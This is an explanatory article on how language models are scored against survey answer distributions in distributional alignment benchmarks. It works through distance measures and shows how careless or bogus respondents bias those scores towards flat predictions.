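# Why noisy survey answers favour high-entropy predictions in distributional alignment benchmarks

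## How language models are scored against survey answers

Distributional alignment is how closely a language model's distribution of answers to a survey question matches that of a group of people. Opinion questions have no correct answer, so researchers compare a model's answers with a population's. Some want to know whose views the model's answers resemble by default. Others hope to use models in place of respondents, to pilot a questionnaire or estimate a poll's results before paying for it, and need to know how far to trust the results.

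Suppose a survey question has four ordered options, running from "a great deal" to "not at all", and 45% of a group choose the first, 30% the second, 15% the third and 10% the fourth. The target is the group's answer distribution, (0.45, 0.30, 0.15, 0.10). In practice, the shares usually include the polling organisation's weights, which correct for kinds of people who are over- or under-represented in the sample. The prediction is the model's distribution over the same four options. The score is a function of the distance between the two distributions, averaged over many questions.

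### Getting a distribution out of a model

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The original method, from *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023), presents each survey question as multiple choice and records the model's probabilities for the letters A, B, C and D as the next token. It then discards the probability of all other tokens and rescales the letters' probabilities to sum to one. The letters typically held at least 30% of the total probability on average, so for some models this method may have discarded more than half of it.

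A second way is to ask the model the same question repeatedly and count its answers. Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts*, ran each model ten times per set-up. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, instead had the model write 30 answers in one go. Small samples introduce error of their own. Meister and colleagues calculated that even 30 draws from the true human distribution would miss it by 0.115 on average, on a scale where 1 is the worst possible.

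The third way is to ask the model for the percentages, for instance in a structured list (A 25%, B 20% and so on). The model then describes the group instead of imitating its members one at a time.

The choice among these methods can greatly affect a model's score. Meister and colleagues told models the bias of a coin and asked them to simulate a flip. The probabilities the models assigned to the letters H and T were far from that bias, while a written sequence of 30 flips and a stated percentage both came much closer. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) reports a similar gap on the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and values. The Jensen–Shannon divergence (defined below) from the human answers was about 0.04 when models were asked for a distribution, and 0.23 to 0.38 when they had to give single answers. A poor score can therefore mean that a model estimates a group's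 answers poorly, or that the method turned a reasonable estimate into an overconfident answer.

### Steering towards a group

Without further instructions, a model gives its default prediction. Researchers steer it to predict the answers of a particular group, such as Democrats or people in Turkey. Santurkar and colleagues tried three kinds of prompt. The first included an earlier survey question, about party for example, with an answer filled in as if the model had given it. The second gave a short first-person biography, and the third instructed the model to pretend to be a member of the group. They measured how well a model could be steered by using whichever prompt worked best on each question, which favours the model.

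Examples are an alternative to personas. Meister and colleagues showed the model the group's real answer distributions for the five questions most similar to a new one, then asked about the new question. This suits practitioners who already have some survey data on the group. Another option is to change the model itself. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (*Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data for Predicting Distributions*, 2025) trained models directly on pairs of a group and its answer distribution.

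### Entropy and the distance measures

Here $p_i$ is the target's share on option $i$, $q_i$ is the prediction's share, and $N$ is the number of options. The worked example uses the prediction (0.70, 0.20, 0.08, 0.02), which *Mind the Gap* (Shankar, S P and colleagues, 2026) uses to explain what a model's answer distribution is. The second prediction is the uniform guess, which gives each option 0.25. *Beyond Averages* (2026) describes such a guess as an uninformed predictor, since it uses no information about the human answers.

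Normalised entropy is a property of a single distribution. It runs from 0, when everything sits on one option, to 1, when the distribution is uniform:

$$H_{\text{norm}}(p) = -\frac{1}{\log_2 N}\sum_{i} p_i \log_2 p_i$$

The target here has a normalised entropy of 0.89, and the prediction has 0.61. The people are fairly divided, and the model's prediction is much more concentrated than their answers.

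Total variation distance adds up the differences option by option and halves the sum:

$$\text{TV}(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - q_i|$$

The differences are 0.25, 0.10, 0.07 and 0.08 for the prediction, and 0.20, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15 for the uniform guess. Both sets give 0.25.

Under total variation the order of the options makes no difference, and Santurkar and colleagues objected to this. If everybody answered "a great deal", a model that put everything on "a fair amount" would be exactly as wrong as one that put everything on "not at all". Wasserstein distance repairs this by counting how far probability has to travel. It is the least total of mass times distance that turns one distribution into the other. On an ordered scale with steps of one, it equals the summed gaps between the running totals, $P_i = p_1 + \dots + p_i$ and $Q_i = q_1 + \dots + q_i$:

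$$W(p,q) = \sum_{i=1}^{N-1} |P_i - Q_i|$$

The target's running totals are 0.45, 0.75 and 0.90, and the prediction's are 0.70, 0.90 and 0.98. The gaps of 0.25, 0.15 and 0.08 sum to 0.48. The uniform guess has running totals of 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75, and its gaps sum to 0.60. Dividing each sum by the largest possible value, $N-1 = 3$, gives normalised distances of 0.16 for the prediction and 0.20 for the uniform guess.

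Kullback–Leibler divergence comes from information theory and works with ratios:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \log_2 \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

It punishes a prediction for giving very little probability to something that people did choose, and it becomes infinite if the prediction gives such an option nothing at all. It also changes when the two distributions swap places. The worked prediction scores 0.257 and the uniform guess 0.218. Nearly all of the 0.257 comes from the fourth option, which 10% of people chose and to which the prediction gave 2%. When the prediction is the uniform guess $u$, the formula collapses to

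$$D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,u) = \log_2 N - H(p),$$

where $H(p)$ is the target's entropy before normalisation. By this measure, the flatter the target, the closer the uniform guess, and nothing else about the target counts.

Jensen–Shannon divergence removes the two awkward features. It averages the Kullback–Leibler divergences of both distributions from their midpoint $m = \tfrac12(p+q)$:

$$\text{JS}(p,q) = \tfrac12 D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,m) + \tfrac12 D_{\text{KL}}(q\,\|\,m)$$

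The Jensen–Shannon divergence is symmetric and lies between 0 and 1 when measured in bits. Its square root is the Jensen–Shannon distance. Papers abbreviate both as JSD, so they are easy to confuse, but they give very different values.

| Distance from the target (0.45, 0.30, 0.15, 0.10) | Prediction (0.70, 0.20, 0.08, 0.02) | Uniform guess (0.25 each) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total variation | 0.25 | 0.25 |
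| Wasserstein, divided by N − 1 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Kullback–Leibler (bits) | 0.257 | 0.218 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence (bits) | 0.056 | 0.056 |
| Jensen–Shannon distance | 0.236 | 0.236 |

Although the prediction puts all four options in the right order and the uniform guess contains no information, the two score equally on total variation and Jensen–Shannon, and the uniform guess scores better on Kullback–Leibler. The prediction scores better only on Wasserstein, because the uniform guess moves probability from the top of the scale to the far end, while much of the prediction's error lies between neighbouring options. This result depends on the numbers chosen, and a slightly more lopsided target would put the prediction ahead on every measure. But it is common for a model to be overconfident when the public is divided.

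### The two original scoring rules

Santurkar and colleagues built OpinionQA from 1,498 questions in 15 polls of the American Trends Panel, the standing panel of the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation. They compared nine language models with the US public as a whole and with 60 demographic groups. Their similarity score subtracts the normalised Wasserstein distance from one and averages over the set of questions $Q$:

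$$A = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q}\left(1 - \frac{W(D_1(q), D_2(q))}{N-1}\right)$$

$D_1$ and $D_2$ are the two answer distributions being compared. A score of 1 means they match exactly on every question. On the worked question, the prediction scores 0.84 and the uniform guess scores 0.80. Some options do not fit on an ordered scale. Santurkar and colleagues left out "Refused" and compared refusal rates separately, and they placed answers such as "Neither" at the average position of the other options.

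GlobalOpinionQA followed within months. In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) took 2,556 questions from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and the World Values Survey, and compared a model's option probabilities with each country's answers. To steer the model, they added a line before the question asking how someone from that country would respond. Their score is one minus the Jensen–Shannon distance, averaged over questions. Zhao, Dang and Grover (2023) point out in *Group Preference Optimization* that the options in this set often have no natural order. Wasserstein distance, which depends on how far apart the options are, would therefore be of little use.

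On the worked question, this rule gives both the prediction and the uniform guess a score of 0.76. *CultureBank* (2024), which reuses the benchmark, writes out the formula with the square root. The abbreviation alone doesn't make the root clear, and someone who left it out would report 0.94 for the same prediction.

Later work has mostly changed the distance measure or the survey. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) generalises the OpinionQA formula to any distance divided by its maximum, using Jensen–Shannon for unordered options and Wasserstein for ordered ones. In 2026, Shankar and colleagues adapted the approach to opinion surveys from across Asia, and *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) scores models on OpinionQA itself.

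### What a score of 0.8 means

Both scores run from 0 to 1, and 1 means that the model's prediction matches the survey answers exactly. Low scores are harder to interpret, so 0.8 should not be read as "80% aligned". A model scores 0 on the OpinionQA scale only if it puts all its probability on one end and everyone chose the other. A uniform guess always scores at least 0.5 on that scale, because even when everyone chooses the same end, its probability lies on average half the scale away. Under the GlobalOpinionQA rule, a uniform guess on a four-option question scores at least about 0.26, while a model that puts all its probability on one answer scores 0 if nobody chose it.

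The appendix to OpinionQA mentions another uninformed baseline, a random model that picks one option per question. On the worked question, this model would score 0.575 on average, against 0.80 for the uniform guess. Neither has any information about the group, so the whole difference of more than 0.2 comes from spreading probability evenly across the options instead of putting it all on one.

The uniform guess's score on the same questions gives a baseline for judging a model. For 500 contentious OpinionQA questions and 22 groups, Suh and colleagues found that the uniform guess had an average Wasserstein distance of 0.178, or a similarity of about 0.82. (Their formula omits the division by $N-1$, but figures this small imply that they applied it.) They also resampled the human respondents and compared each new sample with the original, which gave a distance of 0.031, or a similarity of about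 0.97. That distance estimates the human floor, the distance that arises from chance in the choice of respondents alone. The useful part of the scale on those questions therefore runs from roughly 0.82 to 0.97, and a model that scores 0.80 has done worse than the uniform guess.

Suh and colleagues call the uniform guess an "upper bound" on the distance, but this is true only in the sense that a useful model should stay below it. Beating the uniform guess is also a low bar, because it is not the strongest baseline that uses no information about the particular question. *RADIUS* (2026) compares several model-free baselines on US survey data and finds that one based on a normal distribution consistently beats the uniform guess.

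Santurkar and colleagues put their models' scores in context by comparing them with scores for groups of people. All 60 groups resembled the general public more than any of the nine models did, and most models were about as far from the public as Democrats are from Republicans on climate change. These comparisons show how large a gap is, but they do not distinguish a model that has learned something about the public from one that spreads its probability almost evenly across the options. That distinction matters for the ranking of the models. Against political moderates, ada, the smallest model in the study at 350 million parameters, scored 0.822. The far larger text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had tuned on human feedback and which typically placed more than 99% of its probability on a single option, scored 0.705.

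Durmus and colleagues found the same sharpness in the model they tested. When asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, the model gave the economy a probability of 1.35%, but 41% of Americans, 49% of Turks and 83% of Russians chose it. A prediction of 50% would have been closer to the survey result in all three countries.

Perhaps ada outscored a model hundreds of times its size because its output held more information about public opinion, or perhaps its answers were just flatter. The score alone cannot distinguish these explanations, and the same problem affects any comparison between a sharp model and a flat one. A flat prediction can score well for reasons other than accurate information about opinion. Some respondents may have answered at random, which pulls the target towards uniform. The group may be truly divided, so that a flat prediction is close to the target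 whether or not the model had any basis for it. Or the model may have no information about the group's opinions, in which case a flat prediction is penalised less than a confident mistake.

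## One survey question with a known share of random answers

Suppose 1,000 people answer a survey question with four options. 800 of them give their real opinion, and the other 200 click without reading, spread evenly over the options. If sincere opinion splits (0.70, 0.20, 0.07, 0.03), the 800 readers contribute 560, 160, 56 and 24 answers, and the 200 clickers add 50 to each option, for totals of 610, 210, 106 and 74. The most popular option's share falls from 70% to 61%, while the least popular option's share more than doubles, from 3% to 7.4%, and about two thirds of its answers come from people who never read the question.

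A benchmark built on this poll uses (0.61, 0.21, 0.106, 0.074) as its target. The normalised entropy has risen from 0.62 to 0.76, but we can't tell why from the recorded shares alone, because a group who all read carefully but disagreed more could produce the same four numbers.

From here on, $p$ stands for sincere opinion, $u$ for the uniform distribution, $t$ for the recorded target and $\varepsilon$ for the random-answer share, the fraction of answers that people gave without regard to the question. Then

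$$t = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,u .$$

The algebra and worked numbers below are original calculations, except where a source is named. They assume that careless answers are spread evenly across the options, which is a simplification because some people just tick the first box. I chose $\varepsilon = 0.2$ because it gives round numbers, and it is not an estimate of the share of careless answers in real surveys.

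### How the distances change

Subtracting $u$ from both sides of the formula gives $t - u = (1-\varepsilon)(p-u)$, so every gap between the target and the uniform guess shrinks by the same factor. Total variation shrinks by that factor too, and so does Wasserstein distance, since running totals are just sums of shares. Subtracting $p$ instead gives $t - p = \varepsilon(u-p)$. For both measures, therefore,

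$$d(t,u) = (1-\varepsilon)\,d(p,u), \qquad d(t,p) = \varepsilon\,d(p,u).$$

In the example, the total variation distance between sincere opinion and the uniform guess is 0.45. When 20% of answers are random, the uniform guess scores 0.36, and this improvement of 0.09 comes entirely from the random answers. A model that predicts sincere opinion exactly scores 0.09 instead of the 0 it should get.

A hedged prediction gets the best score. If a prediction starts at $p$ and moves a fraction $\delta$ of the way towards uniform, its distance from the target is $|\varepsilon-\delta|\,d(p,u)$, which is zero when $\delta = \varepsilon$. At $\delta = 2\varepsilon$ the distance is the same as with no hedging. So with 20% random answers, a prediction that is 40% of the way from $p$ to uniform scores the same as $p$ itself.

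The uniform guess beats the model that knows $p$ only if $1-\varepsilon < \varepsilon$, that is, if more than half of the answers are random. A survey with that much noise would be useless. In practice, noise improves the scores of the uniform guess, and of flat predictions generally, relative to models that are partly wrong.

The penalty also depends on the question. When sincere opinion is evenly divided among the options, $d(p,u)$ is close to zero and random answers change almost nothing. When everybody agrees on one of four options, $d(p,u)$ is 0.75, and a 20% random share gives the perfectly informed model a penalty of 0.15. Random answers therefore penalise this model most on consensus questions, where its predictions are most concentrated.

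Jensen–Shannon divergence has no such exact formula, but there is a good approximation near uniform. For small departures it behaves like a sum of squares,

$$\text{JS}(p,u) \approx \frac{N}{8\ln 2}\sum_i (p_i-u_i)^2 ,$$

and shrinking each term by $1-\varepsilon$ shrinks the sum by $(1-\varepsilon)^2$. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$ the uniform guess's divergence should fall to about 64% of its clean value. In the example, where $p$ is some way from uniform, it falls from 0.192 to 0.115 bits, or 60%. The penalty for the model that knows $p$ is also roughly a square, and so it is small, at 0.012 bits. GlobalOpinionQA takes the square root, which brings the shrinkage back to about $1-\varepsilon$.

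For Jensen–Shannon, the threshold is close to one half only when opinion is fairly even, and it drops as opinion becomes more lopsided. On a two-option question where everybody sincerely agrees, the uniform guess scores better than the truth once about 34% of answers are random.

### When the uniform guess overtakes a partly wrong model

A model might predict (0.30, 0.60, 0.07, 0.03) on the same question. Its shares for the two unpopular options are exactly right, but it mixes up the two popular ones, giving the second option far too much and getting the majority view wrong. It still correctly predicts that 90% of people chose one of the first two options.

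| Distance from the target | Predicts sincere opinion | Partly wrong model | Uniform guess |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total variation, no random answers | 0 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Total variation, ε = 0.2 | 0.09 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Jensen–Shannon (bits), no random answers | 0 | 0.135 | 0.192 |
| Jensen–Shannon (bits), ε = 0.2 | 0.012 | 0.119 | 0.115 |
| Kullback–Leibler (bits), no random answers | 0 | 0.539 | 0.755 |
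| Kullback–Leibler (bits), ε = 0.2 | 0.054 | 0.466 | 0.471 |
| Wasserstein, divided by N − 1, no random answers | 0 | 0.133 | 0.357 |
| Wasserstein, divided by N − 1, ε = 0.2 | 0.071 | 0.145 | 0.285 |

The model leads by 0.05 on total variation with clean data and trails by 0.03 with noisy data. The order reverses when 12.5% of answers are random. It also reverses on Jensen–Shannon divergence, just before the random share reaches 20%. The model has a comfortable lead on Kullback–Leibler divergence with clean data, but only a very small one with noisy data.

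Random answers have little effect on the Wasserstein ranking here because the model's mistake is between neighbouring options. The uniform guess would overtake the model only at a random share of 54%. When the model makes a different kind of error, a much smaller share can be enough. Suppose sincere opinion is (0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10) and a model predicts (0.60, 0.25, 0.10, 0.05), which ranks the options correctly but gives too much weight to the first. On clean data, the model's normalised distance is 0.133 and the uniform guess's is 0.167. With 20% random answers, the model's distance rises to 0.167 and the uniform guess's falls to 0.133.

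How wrong does a model have to be before this can happen? By the triangle inequality, random answers can push the target at most $\varepsilon\,d(p,u)$ further from any prediction, while they bring it $\varepsilon\,d(p,u)$ closer to uniform. So for total variation and Wasserstein, the uniform guess can overtake a model $m$ only if

$$d(p,m) > (1-2\varepsilon)\,d(p,u).$$

With 5% random answers, only models whose error was already above 90% of the uniform guess's error can fall behind it. With 20% random answers, the threshold drops to 60%. A model that is clearly better than the uniform guess therefore stays better when the random share is small. If many models in a benchmark score far worse than the uniform guess, a small share of random answers cannot be the main reason.

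The models that reach this bound are the overconfident ones, whose predictions lie on the far side of $p$ from uniform. Errors of the same size towards uniform are penalised less. In the first question, suppose a sharp model puts every share 10% further from 0.25 than it really is, which gives (0.745, 0.195, 0.052, 0.008), and a flat model puts every share 10% closer, which gives (0.655, 0.205, 0.088, 0.052). Both are off by 0.045 in total variation from sincere opinion. Against the target with 20% random answers, the flat model still scores 0.045 but the sharp one scores 0.135, so a leaderboard would show the sharp model three times as far from the public as the flat one. This seems to me more worrying in practice than a uniform guess beating a real model, since most comparisons are between two real models.

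### Hedging because the model does not know

Hedging can improve a model's score even without random answers. Suppose a model can determine that a two-option question splits 80/20 but not which option is ahead. It can commit to one side and predict (0.8, 0.2), or hedge and predict (0.5, 0.5).

On clean data, committing gives a total variation distance of 0 half the time and 0.60 the other half, for an average of 0.30. Hedging gives 0.30 every time. With 20% random answers, the measured split becomes 74/26. A committed prediction is off by 0.06 when it picks the right side and by 0.54 when it picks the wrong one, so the average is still 0.30. The hedged prediction is off by 0.24.

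| Expected distance | Commit, ε = 0 | Hedge, ε = 0 | Commit, ε = 0.2 | Hedge, ε = 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total variation, side unknown | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence (bits), side unknown | 0.139 | 0.073 | 0.113 | 0.045 |
| Jensen–Shannon distance, side unknown | 0.264 | 0.270 | 0.266 | 0.211 |
| Total variation, side known | 0 | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.24 |

On total variation, the two predictions tie on clean data, so hedging's whole advantage of 0.06 comes from the random answers. On Jensen–Shannon divergence, hedging already wins on clean data, with 0.073 against 0.139 for committing, because the measure grows more than proportionally with the error, so one large miss counts for more than two moderate ones. The random answers increase the ratio between the two scores from 1.9 to 2.5. Taking the square root, as GlobalOpinionQA does, puts committing slightly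 ahead on clean data, but hedging is ahead once the random answers are included.

So a good Jensen–Shannon divergence score for a model with flat predictions is not evidence that respondents were careless. Hedging can also improve the score when the model doesn't know which side is ahead, and this remains true after the random answers are removed. If the random answers stay but the model is told which side is ahead, predicting 50/50 makes its score worse, but predicting 74/26 still scores better than the correct 80/20.

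Hedging under uncertainty should be judged differently from hedging to match noisy answers. A 50/50 prediction is accurate about a model's uncertainty when it has no way to tell which side is ahead, and a sensible scoring rule should score that prediction better than a side picked at random. But if a model could correctly predict an 80/20 split and gets a better score for 74/26, the scoring rule is rewarding it for reproducing measurement error.

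A model with weak information about the public might pick the right side 60% of the time. On clean data, committing to 80/20 gives it an expected total variation of 0.24, which is better than the 0.30 from hedging. With 20% random answers, committing gives 0.252 and hedging gives 0.24, so the model scores worse if it uses its information this way. For committing to score better than hedging, the model would have to be right more than 62.5% of the time or trim its prediction to 74/26.

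### Sampling noise can favour sharp predictions

A survey's target is also uncertain because only some people took part. This sampling noise can push the best prediction in the opposite direction from the noise caused by careless answers.

The extreme case is a single respondent. The target then has all its weight on whichever option $i$ that person chose, and the total variation distance from a prediction $q$ is $1-q_i$. Averaged over the people who might have taken part, it is

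$$1 - \sum_i p_i q_i ,$$

and the way to make this small is to put everything on the commonest answer. With sincere opinion at (0.70, 0.20, 0.07, 0.03) and no careless respondents at all, the expected scores are as follows.

| Expected score with one respondent (lower is better) | Predicts sincere opinion | Everything on the commonest answer | Uniform guess |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total variation | 0.464 | 0.300 | 0.750 |
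| Wasserstein, divided by N − 1 | 0.219 | 0.143 | 0.455 |
| Jensen–Shannon (bits) | 0.324 | 0.300 | 0.549 |
| Squared error (Brier score) | 0.464 | 0.600 | 0.750 |
| Log score (bits) | 1.245 | infinite | 2.000 |

On the first three measures, a model that predicts the public's true answer distribution exactly scores worse than one that always puts all its probability on the most popular answer. For Jensen–Shannon, the best prediction is about (0.92, 0.08, 0.00, 0.00), which is still much more concentrated than the true distribution.

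The scores in the last two rows, the log score and the Brier score, are strictly proper, and the others are not. A scoring rule is *proper* if, for a forecaster who believes the shares are $p$, no prediction has a better expected score than $p$ itself. It is *strictly proper* if every other prediction has a worse expected score. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005; journal version 2007) sets out the theory. The log score gives a prediction $q$ a penalty of $-\log q_i$ when answer $i$ is chosen. The Brier score's penalty is the sum of the squared differences between the prediction and an outcome of 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the rest.

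Total variation with one respondent is one minus what Gneiting and Raftery call the linear score, which is the probability $q_i$ predicted for the respondent's answer. They show that this score is improper and say that it "encourages overprediction at the modes". In their example, the true distribution is a bell curve, but a forecaster gets a better expected score by predicting a narrow uniform distribution around the peak than by predicting the bell curve itself.

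Other distances can be checked with a condition due to the statistician Leonard Savage: a symmetric distance can come from a proper rule only if, on a two-option question, it is proportional to the squared difference between the two probabilities. Total variation is the absolute difference, so it fails. Jensen–Shannon gives 1 bit between (1, 0) and (0, 1), so it would have to give 0.25 between (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5), where the difference is half as large, but it gives 0.31. Both distances belong to a family called f-divergences, and *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) notes that Kullback–Leibler is the only member that corresponds to a proper score.

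For ordered scales, the continuous ranked probability score, which weather forecasters use, is a proper alternative to Wasserstein. It adds the squared gaps between running totals instead of their absolute values, and it still penalises a near miss less than a distant one.

*When Synthetic Users Fail* already applies proper scores to survey predictions. It scores predicted distributions by log loss and Brier score at each respondent's actual answer, and finds that the language models at best tie with a baseline and usually do worse. Yet the same models come close to the overall answer shares when asked for a distribution. Although the first task concerns individuals and the second a whole population, the contrast is a reason not to take a small divergence as evidence that a model can predict who gives which answer.

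The bias towards sharpness fades quickly as a poll's sample grows. It arises because a small sample tends to look less varied than the population it came from, with some opinions missing or under-represented by chance. On average, the entropy calculated from $n$ answers to a question with $N$ options falls short of the true entropy by about $(N-1)/2n$ nats (a nat is 1.44 bits). Farnia, Jalali and Ospanov (2026) review this classical result in *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models*. They suggest that it helps explain why image generators produce pictures less varied than the real world, because a model that closely fits a finite sample also reproduces its lack of variety. The shortfall can be large when there are thousands of options, but with four options and 1,000 respondents it is a negligible 0.0015 nats.

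This entropy bias does not affect every measure in the same way. In the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the target from a prediction, the target's entropy appears as a separate term that is the same for all predictions. Sampling noise therefore raises every model's expected score by the same amount and leaves their order alone. In Jensen–Shannon, the entropy of the midpoint depends on both distributions, so the bias varies from one prediction to another. Expanding the expected divergence for large $n$ gives the best prediction as approximately

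$$q^* \approx p + \frac{N}{4n}(p-u).$$

The best prediction moves away from uniform by a fraction $N/4n$, which is the opposite of hedging, whereas random answers would move it towards uniform by a fraction $\varepsilon$. The approximation is surprisingly accurate even for a single respondent and an 80/20 question, where it gives 95/5 and the exact answer is 94/6.

With four options, the fraction is 0.1% for 1,000 respondents and 2% for a subgroup of 50. Sampling noise would cancel a random-answer share of 5% only if about 19 people had answered. Flattening noise therefore far outweighs sampling noise in national samples, and probably outweighs it even in the small demographic groups in some benchmarks. On a two-option question scored by total variation, the best prediction is the median share across repeated samples. This median is always within one respondent of the true share and may be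 above or below it.

Sampling noise helps flat predictions in one way, by adding the most error to accurate models. Suppose 100 people answer the 80/20 question. On average, a perfect prediction will miss the recorded share by about 0.03, while the uniform guess will still miss by 0.30, because chance errors that move the recorded share towards 50% cancel out those that move it away. Sampling noise therefore narrows the gap between the two predictions but cannot close it.

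That leftover distance is the human floor of the previous section, and researchers in other fields have found it too. *Similarity of symbol frequency distributions with heavy tails* (2015) draws two samples from the same distribution of word frequencies, so that the true divergence is zero, and treats any measured divergence as bias. In *UNPREDICTABENCH*, Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can draw random samples from known distributions. For comparison, they used an ordinary random-number generator to sample from the correct distributions, and with 100 draws it still had an average Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.02. For Wasserstein distance, they estimate the floor by pooling the two samples, randomly splitting the pool 999 times into parts of the original sample sizes, and averaging the distances between the parts. They then subtract this floor,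 which makes the score easier to interpret but does not make an improper measure proper.

### Proper scores still reward the noise

Switching to the log score would fix the single-respondent problem but would not correct for careless answers. The log score is proper, so the best prediction is the distribution that the data came from. When the data include random answers, that distribution is $t$, not $p$.

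Weather forecasters face the same problem because their instruments are imperfect. Ferro (2017), in *Measuring forecast performance in the presence of observation error*, points out that when observations contain errors, proper scores favour good forecasts of the observations over good forecasts of the truth, and can rank the worse forecaster higher. Naveau and Bessac (2018), in *Forecast evaluation with imperfect observations and imperfect models*, similarly note that no forecast can on average score better than the distribution of the recorded data. The textbook *Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* (2024) states that noise in the observations generally makes a scoring rule favour more dispersed forecasts, which is the direction of the bias found here.

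The textbook also suggests a remedy: adding the same noise to the forecast before scoring it. For a survey, this means replacing each prediction $q$ with $(1-\varepsilon)q + \varepsilon u$. The total variation or Wasserstein distance to the noisy answers is then exactly $(1-\varepsilon)\,d(p,q)$. Every model's noise-free distance shrinks by the same factor, so the models rank as they would without noise. The partly wrong model from the earlier table now has a distance of 0.32, compared with 0.36 for the uniform guess, and dividing both by $1-\varepsilon = 0.8$ recovers the original 0.40 and 0.45.

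Ferro's approach is to correct the score instead of the forecast, so that its average equals what error-free observations would have given. For evenly spread random answers, the corrected version of any score $s(q,i)$ works out as

$$s^*(q,i) = \frac{s(q,i) - \varepsilon\,\bar{s}(q)}{1-\varepsilon},$$

where $\bar{s}(q)$ is the plain average of the score over all the options. In the example, the ordinary log score on noisy data is 1.995 bits for the partly wrong model and 2.000 for the uniform guess, which is practically a tie. After correction it is 1.784 against 2.000, just as on clean data. Naveau and Bessac offer another correction whose results vary less from sample to sample, but it requires the distribution of the truth as an input. In weather forecasting past records can supply that. In a survey it would mean knowing sincere opinion already.

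These corrections require an accurate estimate of the random share $\varepsilon$ for each question, which cannot be obtained from the answer shares alone. If one question has 2% random answers and another 20%, using a single figure for both will correct one too much and the other too little. Even with the right figures, adding noise to the forecasts gives the noisier question a smaller weight in the average, unless one divides by $1-\varepsilon$ afterwards. The textbook has a similar warning about comparing forecasts across observations with different levels of noise.

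## Careless and bogus respondents in real surveys, and how they are removed

The share of random answers in a real survey depends mostly on how the pollster finds respondents. Opt-in samples consist of people who signed themselves up, usually through websites or adverts that offer a small reward per survey. Probability panels admit only people the pollster has invited. For the American Trends Panel, which supplied every question in OpinionQA, the Pew Research Center draws US home addresses at random and sends invitations by post.

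Kennedy, Hatley and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the Risks to Online Polls From Bogus Respondents*, compared opt-in samples with samples recruited by address. They collected more than 60,000 interviews in March and April 2019 from six online sources, with at least 10,000 from each. Three were opt-in panels, one was a crowdsourcing site where people do small paid tasks, and two were panels recruited by address, including the American Trends Panel. They counted respondents as bogus if they took the survey more than once, reported living outside the United States, gave several irrelevant answers to open-ended questions, or approved of everything. By this definition, bogus respondents made up 7% of the crowdsourced sample, 4% to 6% of the opt-in panel samples, and 1% of each address-recruited sample.

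Money probably explains much of the gap. In Pew Research Center's *Do AI and bogus respondents threaten polling’s future?* (2026), Courtney Kennedy calculates that someone with five automated accounts, each taking 200 opt-in surveys a day at $1 per survey, could make $30,000 a month. A member of Pew's panel takes fewer than two surveys a month at about $11 each, so the same fraud would earn at most $22 a month.

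If 1% of respondents answer at random, the effect on OpinionQA is too small to matter. On the 500 contentious questions that Suh and colleagues used, the uniform guess was 0.178 from the target, and 1% of evenly spread random answers would have reduced that distance by less than 0.002. The human floor on the same questions was 0.031. Bogus respondents therefore cannot explain why flat models score well on OpinionQA, though the 1% does not include genuine panel members who stopped reading halfway through.

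Questions that almost nobody would sincerely answer yes to can be used to estimate a rough upper limit on the total share of random answers. Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* (2024) discusses an opt-in poll in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that "The Holocaust is a myth". When Pew asked 5,140 members of its own panel the same question, 3% of every age group agreed. If half of all random clicks land on agreement, at most 6% of the panel's answers to this question were random. By the same reasoning, the share among under-30s in the opt-in poll could be as high as 40%.

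### Bogus respondents approve of things

Among the bogus respondents in the 2019 data, 78% approved of Donald Trump's performance as president and 84% approved of Barack Obama's health care law, a combination rare among real Americans. If their answers had been spread evenly across two options, both figures would be near 50%. Some seemed to think they were reviewing a product and wrote "Great product" in reply to open-ended questions about politics.

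Seven questions in the survey let respondents give a favourable answer about subjects as different as Vladimir Putin, Angela Merkel and the health care law. About 4% of crowdsourced respondents and 1% to 3% of those in the opt-in panels approved of all seven, while the share in the address-recruited panels rounded to zero. Pew Research Center then repeated the test with the answers in random order and confirmed that these people were looking for the positive option, regardless of its position.

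Bogus respondents' preference for positive answers moves results more than random clicking would. In one opt-in panel, 6% of interviews were bogus, and Trump's approval was 42% with them and 40% without them. If those 6% had clicked at random, approval would have been about 40.6%, so their preference for positive answers moved the figure roughly three times as far as random clicking would have. Results hardly changed on questions with no obviously positive answer. When people were asked which party they trust more with the economy, Pew Research Center reports no change in two of the three opt-in panels.

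Bogus respondents who approve of everything flatten the target distribution when fewer than half of sincere respondents approve, as with Trump, because they bring the split closer to even. They sharpen it when a majority of sincere respondents already approves.

Older quality checks missed this. Respondents who answered too fast or failed an attention check approved of the health care law at rates of 51% to 58%, against 56% for the whole sample. These figures don't show that such respondents did no harm, because random clicking would give almost the same result on a question with a nearly even split.

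### Three ways of purging bogus cases

Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, tested newer screening methods on 11,114 opt-in respondents whom Pew surveyed on 14–19 November 2024. Pew kept every respondent in the survey, and Mercer then worked out whom each method would have removed, reweighted the remaining cases to match the US adult population, and compared the results.

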